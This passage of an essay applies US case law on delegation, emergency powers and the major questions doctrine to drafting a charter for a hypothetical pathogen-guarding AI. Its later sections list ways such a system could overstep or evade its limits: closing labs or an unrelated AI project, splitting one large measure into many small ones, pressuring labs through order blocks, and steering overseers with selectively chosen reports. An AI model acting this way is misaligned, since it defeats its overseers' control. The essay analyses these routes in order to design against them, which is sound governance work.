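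An express prohibition bars the act it names. In 2009 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration set standards for tobacco products but forbade it to ban all cigarettes or to cut their nicotine to zero. In January 2025 the agency proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, which it considered low enough to make cigarettes barely addictive. The proposal came close to what Congress had prohibited without violating the prohibition.

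Required findings make a power depend on facts. In *Hampton*, the President could change the duty only after finding a difference in production costs. Such a requirement works best when someone else can check the finding. Customs figures are easier to check than a forecast about a pathogen nobody has made yet.

A spending cap limits how much a body can do, even if nobody has foreseen what it will do. In a 1989 case about pipeline safety, fees were capped at 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the programme that year. Justice Gorsuch has defended caps for another reason, arguing that every member of Congress would have to explain even an absurdly high cap to voters, so Congress would probably choose a lower one.

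When a power has an expiry date, those who want it to continue must get it renewed. In 1994 Kenneth Starr, an independent counsel (a prosecutor outside the President's control), took over an inquiry into an Arkansas property deal. By 1998 he was investigating President Clinton's affair with a White House intern. A panel of judges had widened his task at the Attorney General's request, as the independent counsel statute allowed. But Congress had renewed the statute for only five years, and let it lapse in 1999.

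FCC regulations also limit the private company that manages the telephone fund, which "may not make policy" and must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear. The challengers called the FCC's approval of the company's figures a rubber stamp. The Supreme Court answered that how often the FCC disagrees does not matter, as long as nothing takes effect without its approval. That may be a fair rule for a company that adds up other firms' revenue estimates, but under the same rule, oversight of a guardian AI would satisfy the law even if the overseers approved every proposal they could not understand.

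### Emergency powers that run out

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, combined several of these devices. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and expected more attacks, including some with biological toxins. He feared a cycle in which every attack brought more repressive laws that never went away. He thought a government that did nothing would lose public support, so he accepted emergency measures but wanted them to be short, with some extreme measures forbidden throughout.

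In his scheme, the executive acts alone only until the legislature can vote. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for a couple of months. Extending it for another two months takes 60% of the votes, the two months after that take 70%, and every later renewal takes 80%. In a chamber of 100, 21 members could eventually end the emergency.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Ackerman thought needed radical revision, works in almost the opposite way. The President can renew an emergency every year by giving notice, and if he vetoes an attempt to end it, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. In 1979 Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

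In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) objected to the whole idea of an emergency constitution and scorned talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of grave peril. Their worry also applies to a guardian, since an emergency procedure makes extra powers easier to ask for. Without one, though, drafters would feel more pressure to put a general clause in the charter, and that clause would apply all the time.

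### The case for vague mandates

The best argument for vagueness is that lawmakers cannot foresee every danger. In 1996 the FCC was debating whether to subsidise touch-tone dialling, and three-quarters of American adults now live in homes without a landline. Kagan observed that the universal service programme would be obsolete if Congress had defined it as a landline in every home. A charter limited to mail-order DNA could go out of date in the same way, with higher stakes.

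Gorsuch replied that legislators also have a bad reason to be vague, because vagueness lets them leave unpopular choices to an agency and avoid the blame. The telephone statute itself contains a more useful reply. Congress fixed the recipients but left open the technology, which it could not predict. A charter can likewise fix what the system may do about pathogens and leave open which pathogens it covers. If a new danger calls for a new power, the system can ask for it. Kavanaugh suggested something similar for agencies outside the President's control, which might have to submit their rules to Congress before the rules took effect.

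Asking the overseers takes time, and they may say no. Whether the system should ask anyway depends on how fast the danger moves and how much people trust the system's judgment. Congress can accept considerable vagueness in a statute partly because it can amend the statute later, but the overseers of a guardian may not have that chance.

### The charter redrafted

The following version, also invented, uses all of these devices.

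> 1. The system shall help prevent the release of engineered pathogens able to kill more than one million people.
> 2. For this purpose alone, it may inspect orders placed with makers of synthetic DNA, and may block any order once, for up to 14 days. It has no other powers.
> 3. Before it blocks an order, it shall send the overseers the sequence that could form part of such a pathogen, with its evidence.
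> 4. It may block no more than 200 orders a month.
> 5. It shall not close, take over or disable any laboratory, company or computer system. No vote under clause 6 can lift this ban.
> 6. If it finds a danger that these powers cannot meet, it shall tell the overseers. They may grant it one further named power for 60 days by a simple majority, and may renew that power for 60 days at a time by majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%.
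> 7. Where this charter is unclear, the system shall ask the overseers and shall not act until they answer.
> 8. This charter lapses after two years unless the overseers renew it.

The first change is to the system's duty. The old charter required it to "prevent" a release, which made it responsible for a result and gave it an argument for any power it might need to achieve that result. The new charter requires it only to help prevent a release, using the listed powers.

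Act A, blocking one suspicious DNA order, remains lawful if the system sends its evidence first. The block ends after 14 days, and the police or a court must take over by then.

Act B, the compulsory monitoring software, is currently outside the system's powers. The overseers could allow it for 60 days by a simple majority, but they would need an 80% majority to keep it for more than six months. Someone might object that forcing software onto a laboratory's computers amounts to taking them over, which clause 5 forbids. Careful drafting, which some researchers now delegate to software when the rules are for AI systems, would settle that question but leave others like it. Clause 7 requires the system to wait while people settle them.

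Act C, shutting down the unrelated AI project, fails because the system has no such power and because clause 5 forbids it even in an emergency. Cutting off the project's electricity instead would also fail, because electricity is not on the list, so the drafters did not need to anticipate that act.

If the system's estimates were right, these limits would lead to more deaths. On the invented figures used earlier, act B lowered the chance of a release from 0.9% to 0.5%. If the pathogen would kill a million people, the overseers' refusal of the software would mean 4,000 more deaths on average. Act C would have saved another 100 lives. Anyone who prefers the redraft has to believe that the estimates are unreliable, or that some decisions belong to people even when they decide badly.

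The redraft would not stop the system from slowing the AI project indirectly, by aiming its 200 monthly blocks at the laboratories that work with the project. Clause 3 helps only if the overseers can judge the evidence, which can be hard because dangerous viruses share much of their DNA with harmless ones.

Clause 6 has a different weakness, which is that the overseers vote on evidence the system supplies. Ackerman's rising majorities rely on fear fading as the months pass, but a maximiser that wanted to keep act B would have a reason to keep the overseers frightened, and it might do so with carefully chosen true reports. It could even get act C done this way, by reporting that the AI project was dangerous and leaving a government to close it. The charter could hardly forbid such a report, because clause 6 requires the system to tell the overseers about dangers it cannot meet.

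## How have courts read mandates written for emergencies?

The redrafted charter lets the overseers vote on new powers once a danger has appeared. Legislatures often grant emergency powers in advance instead, and in general terms, because they cannot know which emergency will come. The original charter did the same in its closing clause on "such other measures".

American officials have used laws written for emergencies to stop evictions, require vaccinations, cancel student debt and tax imports. The Supreme Court ruled on all of these actions between 2021 and 2026, usually against the officials. In several of the rulings, justices relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast significance to show that Congress clearly authorised it, even if the wording of the statute could cover that power.

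### How the doctrine developed

Krishnakumar (2024), in *What the New Major Questions Doctrine Is Not*, counts only five cases between 1994 and 2020 in which the Court reasoned this way. The best known is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed authority over cigarettes under a statute covering products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine does affect the body, but the agency had told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that understanding. Five justices concluded that Congress would not have left such an important decision to the agency "in so cryptic a fashion".

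In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court reviewed the EPA's interpretation of its permit rules for large polluters as covering greenhouse gases. Ordinary buildings emit a lot of carbon dioxide, so the rules could have covered offices, schools and churches. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court expects Congress "to speak clearly" if it wants an agency to make decisions of vast economic and political significance.

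A Supreme Court majority first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had based earlier limits on changes a plant could make itself, such as installing cleaner equipment. In 2015 it based them on a shift across the whole grid from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Six justices accepted that the dictionary definition of "system" could cover such a shift, but they held that the EPA needed clear authorisation from Congress and did not have it.

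In his dissent in the Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Justice Kavanaugh identified four reasons the Court has given for doubting that a statute clearly authorises an agency's action. The Court is more doubtful when the agency finds a new power in an old statute, when its officials had never read the statute that way before, when the subject lies outside its usual field, and when it relies on obscure or indirect wording. He added that Congress does not have to name the exact power.

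Krishnakumar doubts that courts can use the doctrine to find out what a statute means. An ordinary reader would not know how much a policy costs or what an agency did forty years ago, and judges have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as important. She thinks the doctrine is better described as a new test for reviewing agencies, or as pragmatism in the language of a clear-statement rule, under which a text has a certain effect only if it plainly says so.

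### The eviction ban

The charter's general clause closely follows one in the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which lets federal health officials make regulations they judge necessary to stop diseases from spreading between states. The Act then lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, and ends with "other measures" the officials judge necessary.

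Congress banned many evictions for 120 days in March 2020. After that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own under the 1944 Act. According to Larkin's *The Sturm und Drang of the CDC's Home Eviction Moratorium*, the agency estimated that 30 to 40 million people could be at risk of eviction and reasoned that they would move in with relatives or into shelters and spread the virus there.

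In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the CDC's eviction ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh thought the CDC had exceeded its powers, but he cast the fifth vote to keep the ban because it had only a few weeks left to run. He wrote that any extension would need a new law. Congress did not pass one, and in August the CDC issued a new ban for counties with substantial or high levels of transmission, which covered at least 80% of the country.

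Six Supreme Court justices ended the CDC's eviction ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). They interpreted the statute's general words in light of the specific measures it lists, such as fumigation. Those measures act on the disease itself, by identifying, isolating or destroying it, while an eviction ban affects the disease only through a chain of later events. The justices warned that the CDC's reading would also let it order free grocery deliveries to the sick or free computers for people working from home. They used the major questions doctrine only as a second argument, in case the text was ambiguous.

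Justice Breyer, who dissented with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, pointed out that the CDC may order quarantines, which restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. This objection is fair if only the severity of a measure matters, but the majority was concerned with the kind of measure, as Lord Cairns had been when he read "general contractors" to cover only contracts like those of mechanical engineers.

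### Two vaccine rules and a loan programme

On 13 January 2022 the Court decided two cases about Covid vaccination and reached opposite results. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had ordered employers with at least 100 employees to require workers either to be vaccinated or to wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule covered 84 million people. OSHA's 1970 statute concerned "safe and healthful working conditions" and allowed emergency standards against grave dangers.

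The Supreme Court (2022) blocked OSHA's Covid vaccine-or-test rule by six votes to three in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority reasoned that people can catch Covid anywhere, so it is a hazard of daily life rather than of work in particular. OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health rule in its half century of existence. The government estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, but the majority said that elected officials should weigh such benefits.

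In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of health workers by five votes to four. The statute did not mention vaccines, but it let the Secretary of Health and Human Services require hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to meet conditions he found "necessary" for patients' health and safety. As the dissenters objected, the federal government had not traditionally required such vaccinations. But it already had detailed rules on infection control in hospitals, and many states required health workers to be vaccinated against other diseases.

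Both rules were new, expensive and aimed at the same virus, and only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. The agency's usual field seems to have mattered most to them. Protecting patients from infection is a normal part of regulating hospitals, so even a large rule for that purpose isn't necessarily suspicious.

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a law that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student loans in a national emergency. The Secretary invoked it during the pandemic to cancel about $430 billion of debt. Six justices held that "modify" means to make modest changes, that the Secretary had in effect written a new programme, and that he lacked the clear authorisation the major questions doctrine requires. The majority rejected the government's argument that the whole point of an emergency law is to give officials discretion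 when something unforeseen happens. Justice Barrett's concurrence used the example of a babysitter to defend the doctrine as common sense about how people delegate.

### Tariffs under an emergency law

*Learning Resources* concerned the most expensive of these claims. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies once the President declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. It lists nine verbs for what he may then do, including "investigate", "prohibit" and "regulate", and eleven kinds of transaction to which they apply, including "importation".

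In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10% on most Chinese goods, and then at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% within about ten weeks. His lawyers argued that the power to "regulate ... importation" allowed a tariff on any product from any country, at any rate, for any length of time. They also argued that no court could review his decision that an emergency existed.

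Small businesses and twelve states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*.

All six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of IEEPA. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not find any federal statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates share trading but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.

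The justices disagreed about whether they also needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it. He noted that when Congress had let presidents impose tariffs before, it had used words such as "duty" and had usually set limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. The government itself claimed that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, about nine times the sum at stake in the student loan case.

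Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary. She paired the nine verbs with the eleven kinds of transaction to get 99 powers, none of which raises revenue unless "regulate importation" does. Jackson also relied on congressional committee reports that described the power as one to control or freeze foreign-owned property.

Gorsuch accused the three justices of inconsistency because they had read equally broad words generously in the cases about evictions, vaccines and loans. Kagan replied that she had read each statute in its context, and the contexts differed. Barrett agreed with Gorsuch about the result but not about the doctrine, which she sees as part of ordinary interpretation. She objected to any version that makes judges choose a worse reading of a statute to push decisions back to Congress.

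Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. In 1971 President Nixon had put a 10% surcharge on most imports, and his lawyers defended it in court by citing the same words in an earlier statute. An appeals court accepted that defence two years before Congress copied the words into IEEPA. Kavanaugh also found it odd that, under the majority's ruling, the President may still ban all imports from China but may not charge a $1 tariff on them. He argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress has always given presidents wide discretion. Thomas went further in a separate dissent, arguing that Congress may hand over its tariff power without limits.

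We can therefore learn less about the doctrine from the case than its size suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the parts of Roberts's opinion that only three justices joined are not binding. In the Regulatory Review, Ronald Levin sees no sign that Roberts would have decided any point differently without the doctrine, and he expects the doctrine to matter less than once seemed likely.

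The votes also raise doubts about how neutral these readings are. In the cases about evictions, the workplace vaccine rule, loans and tariffs, six of the nine current justices accepted the broad reading only when the sitting president was from the same party as the president who had appointed them. Four cases are not many, and Kagan may be right that the statutes differ. But "vast significance" and "clear authorisation" are vague enough that a reader's sympathies can affect the answer.

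### Should emergency laws be an exception?

Roberts refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine. The government had argued for an exemption because Congress writes these laws to deal with the largest problems, but Roberts wrote that a statute about major problems does not necessarily delegate every major power its words might cover. He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force. Only three justices signed this part of his opinion, but a majority had rejected nearly the same argument in the student loan case.

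The dissenters make a serious argument in reply, that Congress writes emergency powers broadly on purpose. Kavanaugh pointed out that Congress passed IEEPA while it was cutting back presidential power after Vietnam and Watergate. It added new procedures and reporting duties but kept the broad phrase, because it wanted presidents to have tools for crises that nobody could foresee. Kagan made much the same argument for the loan programme in 2023. If the breadth was deliberate, judges who read the words narrowly are overruling Congress, the principal they claim to protect.

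Gorsuch replied that reading a statute too broadly is harder to correct than reading it too narrowly. If a court reads it too narrowly, Congress can pass a clearer one, and the President, who wants the power, will sign it. If the court reads it too broadly, Congress can take the power back only with the President's signature or two-thirds of each house. Kavanaugh answered that Congress can also refuse to fund what the President does. That works against agencies and presidents because they need money every year. A guardian AI might not need its overseers' money, and it would probably count the loss of a power as an increase in risk, so Gorsuch's argument is stronger for a guardian than for a president.

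The complaint that judges frustrate deliberately broad laws is also weaker for a guardian, because the drafters of a new charter can state in it that general words are not enough to grant major powers. Congress wrote these laws in 1944, 1970, 1977 and 2003, before anybody had announced that rule. Drafters who want the system to have a drastic power only need to name it. Barrett's worry about judges imposing their own rules on Congress would not arise either, because the principal would have chosen the rule.

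### The doctrine as a default for a guardian

A default is what the system does when its charter does not settle a question. Under the narrow default, the system would have to ask for any major power its charter does not clearly grant.

Some of the signs judges use to detect overreach would need changing for AI systems. A new charter has no history, so at first there would be no earlier interpretations to compare with the system's current one. Judges can also ask whether an agency has strayed outside its expertise. A housing policy from a public health agency looks suspicious partly because the agency's staff know little about housing. A very capable AI might know more than anyone about housing, vaccines and trade, so its expertise would not show where its mandate ends. Overseers would have to compare the measure with the purpose written in the charter and ask how many steps lie between them.

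Gorsuch found a better model in older private law. English and American courts read powers of attorney strictly and did not let an agent do anything extraordinary without express authorization. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine borrowed money in his principal's name to deal with an emergency. The court held that he had no authority to borrow, even out of necessity, because running a mine does not usually involve borrowing. Gorsuch described judges who reasoned this way as "pro-principal", not hostile to agents.

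### What asking first costs

The mine's owner might have been worse off if the manager had done nothing and the mine had closed before anyone could reach the owner. A guardian's inaction can harm its overseers in the same way.

The numbers in this example are invented. The guardian detects signs of a plot and seeks to close a group of laboratories, a power its charter does not clearly grant. The danger has a 20% chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, 10,000 people will die. If it is not real, closing the laboratories will delay medicines and cause 1,000 deaths. The overseers need three days to decide, and they decide correctly. The table shows the average number of deaths from mistakes.

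| When the harm would arrive | The system acts at once | The system asks first |
|---|---|---|
| In 30 days | 800 | 0 |
| In 1 day | 800 | 2,000 |

Acting at once causes 800 deaths on average, whether the harm is a month or a day away, because 80% of the closures are needless and each needless closure kills 1,000 people. Asking first causes no deaths if the harm is a month away. Even if the overseers wrongly refused one real request in ten, the average would be only 200. But if the harm is a day away, the answer comes too late, and the 20% chance of 10,000 deaths means 2,000 deaths on average.

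The second row depends on the 20% figure, which comes from the system. If only 5% of such warnings were real, acting at once would lead to 950 deaths on average and waiting would lead to 500, so the overseers should prefer to wait even with a day's notice. The two policies lead to the same average number of deaths when about 9% of the warnings are real. Nobody could know the true figure at the start, since engineered pandemics are rare. One advantage of asking is that the overseers can check afterward which of the slow requests were justified. They could then grant powers for fast dangers based on that record.

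One compromise is to name in the charter the measures that are too urgent to wait for permission. This is safer than letting the system act without permission whenever there is no time to ask, which would give a maximiser a reason to report dangers late. Makers can ship synthetic DNA within days, so a temporary block belongs on the list, but a measure that rests on a ten-year forecast does not.

In the American cases, Congress was the principal, and it mostly had time to answer. Nearly a year passed between the CDC's first eviction ban and the ruling against it, and Congress voted on evictions twice in 2020. Trade deficits had lasted for decades. Still, Congress never passed a law on vaccination at work, and if the government's estimate was right, people died because the rule did not take effect. A group of rival governments overseeing a guardian could be slower than Congress. Under the night-watchman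 proposal's consensus rule, a single major power could leave an urgent request unanswered.

I would still choose the narrow default for a new guardian, because its estimates have no track record and its mistakes may be hard to undo.

 

### Ways round the doctrine

An agency that expects judges to require clear authorisation can try to make its action look smaller. The CDC did this when it replaced a national eviction ban with one limited to counties with high transmission, but the attempt failed because the new ban still covered most of the country.

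Officials have had more success with other methods. After it lost the student loan case, the Biden administration approved debt relief group by group, through existing programmes for public servants, disabled borrowers and others. By January 2025 it had approved more than $180 billion for about five million people. Much of this relief was simply lawful, because Congress had created those programmes by name. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued cryptocurrency firms one at a time without first writing a rule for the industry, and in 2023 and 2024 federal judges rejected the firms' argument that this raised a major question. Officials can also switch to another statute. President Trump reimposed some tariffs under other trade laws, and opponents are challenging those tariffs too, The Regulatory Review reports. Some of those laws have the caps and procedures that IEEPA lacks, so switching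 to them can be what the doctrine's supporters want.

Splitting one large rule into small ones is the most worrying way for a guardian AI to evade its limits. Suppose the overseers decide that any measure costing more than $100 million needs clear authorisation. Requiring monitoring software in 10,000 laboratories, at $50,000 each, would cost $500 million, so the system would have to ask. But if it issued ten separate orders, each for a different type of laboratory and costing $50 million, it would never have to ask. An AI could issue all ten in an afternoon, whereas an agency needs months or years to write ten rules, which gives its opponents time to notice the pattern.

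The overseers could add together all measures that serve the same end, but they would have to decide which measures belong together, and the system would know more about that than they do. A limit on the total number of actions, like the redraft's 200 blocks a month, is cruder but much easier to check. A system may also take small steps without trying to evade its limits. If it starts with ten laboratories and waits for comments, the overseers can object while the consequences are still small.

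A system could also achieve most of act B without commanding any laboratory to act. It could block laboratories' DNA orders and release each one as soon as the laboratory agrees to install the software. Each block would use a power the charter names.

### Acts A, B and C

Act A, blocking one suspicious DNA order, raises no major question, and the charter names the power. Blocking every DNA order in the world is a harder case, because it would be far more drastic than act B, yet the charter's words cover it. Kavanaugh's complaint about the $1 tariff applies here, because judges who look for a named power may allow an extreme use of it and forbid a mild measure of another kind. The doctrine therefore can't replace a cap on the powers the charter names.

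Act B, compulsory monitoring software in every laboratory, is the kind of claim the doctrine was made to address. It covers a whole industry, and the system's only basis for it is the phrase "such other measures". The eviction ruling suggests that a court would limit those words to measures like inspecting and blocking orders. The system's best precedent is *Biden v. Missouri*. If governments already inspected laboratories closely and some already required such software, the overseers could see act B as a normal part of the system's job. Otherwise, the claim would probably fail.

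Act C, closing an unrelated AI project, has the weakest connection to the charter. The project might make pathogens easier to design, somebody might then design one, and that person might release it. The CDC's argument about evictions had fewer steps and a faster result. But closing one project might cost only a few million dollars, and a judge could decide that this is too small to be a major question. The doctrine would then not apply, and a court would have to reject act C on an ordinary reading of the general clause, as Kagan did with the tariffs. A guardian should therefore need clear authorisation for any kind of measure its charter does not name, however small.

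## Do ordinary readers take a broad grant of power narrowly?

If people assume that a general instruction does not cover drastic measures, the drafters of a guardian's charter would hardly need to rule them out. Justice Barrett made a similar claim about how people understand instructions when she defended the major questions doctrine in the student loan case. Three legal scholars asked several hundred Americans about her example, and most disagreed with her.

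### The babysitter

Barrett is a textualist, so she thinks judges should read a statute as an ordinary reader would. A rule that makes judges reject a statute's best reading to protect Congress fits badly with that view. In her solo concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*, she argued that the major questions doctrine is not such a rule.

Barrett asked readers to imagine a parent who hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the instruction covered ice cream or a film but not this trip, unless the parent had said more or the circumstances showed that the trip was allowed. For example, the parent might have left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a budget of $2,000, or the babysitter might be the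 children's grandparent. In another example, a grocer who usually stocks 200 apples sends a clerk to buy more, and Barrett thought the clerk had no authority to buy 1,000.

Her argument has three premises:

1. People read an instruction in its context, and common sense is part of the context.
2. In context, a general instruction does not cover a very large or unusual act unless the speaker or the circumstances make that clear.
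3. A statute that gives an agency power is an instruction of this sort, and readers expect Congress to make the biggest decisions itself because the Constitution puts it in charge of national policy.

If all three are true, a judge who asks for clear authorisation is working out what the statute means and is not overriding it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. A mother who tells a child with a small cut "you're not going to die" means only that the cut won't kill the child. The second premise is a much stronger claim, and because it is about how people behave, a survey can test it.

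### What people said about the trip

Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, recruited about 500 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 475 who passed their attention checks. Everyone read about a parent who goes away from Saturday morning to Sunday night and tells the babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each person then read one of five endings, assigned at random, and in all five the children had fun.

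The researchers asked whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction. They also asked people to rate how reasonable the act was as a response to the instruction, from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable). The table includes results from a later repeat with 445 new people.

| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction | Same question, repeat survey | Reasonableness, first survey |
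|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film for everyone | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and never used the credit card | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to the amusement park overnight | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 85–89% | 81% | 3.32 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

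(The paper gives both 85% and 89% for the private film.)

Barrett offered the trip as an example of an act outside the instruction, but 92% of respondents said it was within it. They thought the trip was less reasonable than pizza, but treated reasonableness as separate from whether the babysitter had followed the instruction. Their answers about the alligator show this best. They rated hiring it slightly less reasonable than watching a film alone. Yet nine in ten said the babysitter who hired the alligator, which was at least for the children, had followed the instruction, while very few said so of the one who watched the film.

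Tobia and colleagues read the second premise as a claim that a general instruction covers only the most reasonable ways of carrying it out. Barrett did not quite say that, since she could accept that a babysitter has some freedom to choose badly and still think that some acts are too big. But the survey also counts against this weaker claim, because the trip was her own example of an act that is too big. Respondents might have answered differently about a more extreme trip, such as a flight to Disneyland Paris, but nobody tested one.

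Many respondents objected to the babysitter who played card games and spent nothing, which surprised the researchers. Tobia and colleagues suggest that ordinary readers worry more about an agent who does too little than about one who does too much, because they see a grant of power mainly as a job to get done. That would be a problem for anyone who wants a guardian to hold back, but the evidence is thin. Barrett's parent handed over the card and asked that the children have fun, whereas the parent in the survey said "Use this credit card", so a babysitter who never used it had ignored part of the instruction. The share who objected also fell from 49% to 30% in the repeat.

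### Raising the stakes

Ilan Wurman, a law professor, defends the doctrine in another way. He argues that people are slower to call a text clear when a lot depends on it, so a broad statute that seems clear in a small matter may be unclear in a large one. The idea comes from a philosophers' example in which Bob wants to deposit money on a Friday but sees a long queue at the bank. He tells his wife that he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. Many philosophers say that Bob knows this if little depends on it, but not if a large payment will fail unless the money arrives by Monday.

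Tobia and colleagues gave one version or the other to 469 people. When little was at stake, 95% agreed that Bob knew, and when a lot was at stake, 86% did. They then showed each person one of four rules from the bank's website, ranging from "The bank is open on Saturdays" to "The bank is open during regular business hours", and asked whether it was clear about Saturday. The stakes made no detectable difference to the answers. Wurman objected that they should have asked whether the rule was clear to Bob, who had the money to lose. The researchers asked that in the repeat survey and again found no effect.

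This is a fair test of Wurman's example but a weak test of his conclusion. A bank's opening hours do not give anyone power. The babysitter survey did not compare a cheap trip with an expensive one, so it did not test whether higher stakes narrow an instruction.

Other experiments that the paper reviews suggest that stakes affect whether people will act on a claim without checking it again. In one, people imagined that they had proofread a joint essay three times and told their partner that they knew it had no typos left. If the partner then mentioned liking the Backstreet Boys, 94% stood by the claim. If the partner revealed that a scholarship depended on the essay, 76% did, although the evidence for the claim was the same.

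### Were the questions fair?

Wurman also objected to the wording of the babysitter survey. It asked whether the babysitter had violated the instruction to make sure the children have fun, which almost forces the answer no, because any trip the children enjoy follows that instruction. He predicted that people would answer differently if asked whether the parent had authorised the trip. He was right to separate the two questions, since carrying out a task is different from having the power to use a particular means. But his prediction was wrong, as 85% of people in the repeat survey said that the instruction authorised the trip.

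The results were better for him when the researchers asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow the trip. Only 57% said yes. Textualists claim to be asking about the ordinary reader, and the public was nearly split on that question, so the result doesn't support a firm rule for either side.

Another complaint was about who answered the survey. In *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Josh Blackman wrote that as a father he would be incensed by the trip and would almost certainly fire the babysitter. He wondered how many of the respondents had children. In the repeat survey, 7% of parents and 10% of people who had hired a babysitter thought the trip violated the instruction, against 8% overall. If the five endings were evenly spread, only about 34 parents and 19 people who had hired a babysitter read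 about the trip, so each group's percentage rests on two or three people. Still, if most parents shared Blackman's view, many more of those 34 would have said the trip violated the instruction.

Ilya Somin, another law professor, had defended the doctrine on much the same grounds as Barrett. In *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he admitted that the result surprised him and counted against his view. But he pointed out that parents who leave their children with someone for a whole weekend already trust that person a great deal, so allowing a trip may take only a little more trust. The trip may also add only modestly to the expense. At his rate of $20 to $25 an hour, 36 hours of babysitting would cost $720 to $900, and he put the hotel and tickets at $200 to $300. Congress has much less reason to trust an agency, which the opposing party may control after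 the next election.

Somin's reply does not justify Barrett's example, since she chose the weekend babysitter herself. But it does show that the result may not apply to agencies, or to a new guardian AI with no record to trust. He asked for surveys that cover more kinds of delegation, including some where the principal does not already trust the agent. Until someone runs them, his explanation is plausible but untested.

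### Ordinary readers or trained ones?

Squitieri argues in *Placing Legal Context in Context* that a survey is the wrong tool, because textualists treat "ordinary meaning" as mainly a legal concept, the meaning that an imagined reasonable reader would reach after taking the law into account. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court used legal analysis, not a survey, to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables under a tariff law. The imagined reader of a statute knows that the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, but the people in the survey were thinking about a babysitter, so they had no such background in mind.

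If only legal context matters, the survey does not undermine the doctrine, but the babysitter example is no longer evidence either, and Barrett loses the appeal to common sense that made her argument attractive. The tomato case also helps Squitieri less than he suggests, because the Court relied on what people call tomatoes in everyday speech. As a professor, Barrett wrote that the textualist case for a canon of construction (a rule of thumb for reading legal texts) is weaker if the canon does not match common usage. Squitieri concedes that reconciling this with his view takes some "elbow grease".

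Squitieri doesn't accept Barrett's version of the doctrine anyway. Presidents help make federal law because they can propose and veto bills, so we should expect them to sometimes win major powers for their agencies. He sees no reason for judges to read statutes as if Congress always wanted to keep those powers.

Barrett has since put more weight on legal context herself. In the 2026 tariff case, Justice Gorsuch objected that common sense fails to explain many of the Court's major questions decisions. Barrett called the view that common sense alone explains them a "straw man" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) and replied that the Constitution's structure is also part of the context (*Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*).

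That answer is of little use to the drafters of a guardian's charter. A new charter has no constitution or two centuries of practice from which a reader could infer which decisions the drafters meant to keep. Unless they write that background down, a reader can rely only on the words and common sense, much like the people in the survey.

### Three different questions

Barrett and her critics often seem to be answering different questions about the same trip: what the parent's words cover, what the parent wanted, and what the babysitter should have asked about before going.

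Most of the survey is about the words of the instruction, whereas Blackman's anger is about the parent's wishes. A parent can reasonably fire a babysitter who broke no instruction. Barrett's example of the grocer's clerk involves both the words and the wishes, because in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent's authority depends partly on what he reasonably believes the person he acts for wants.

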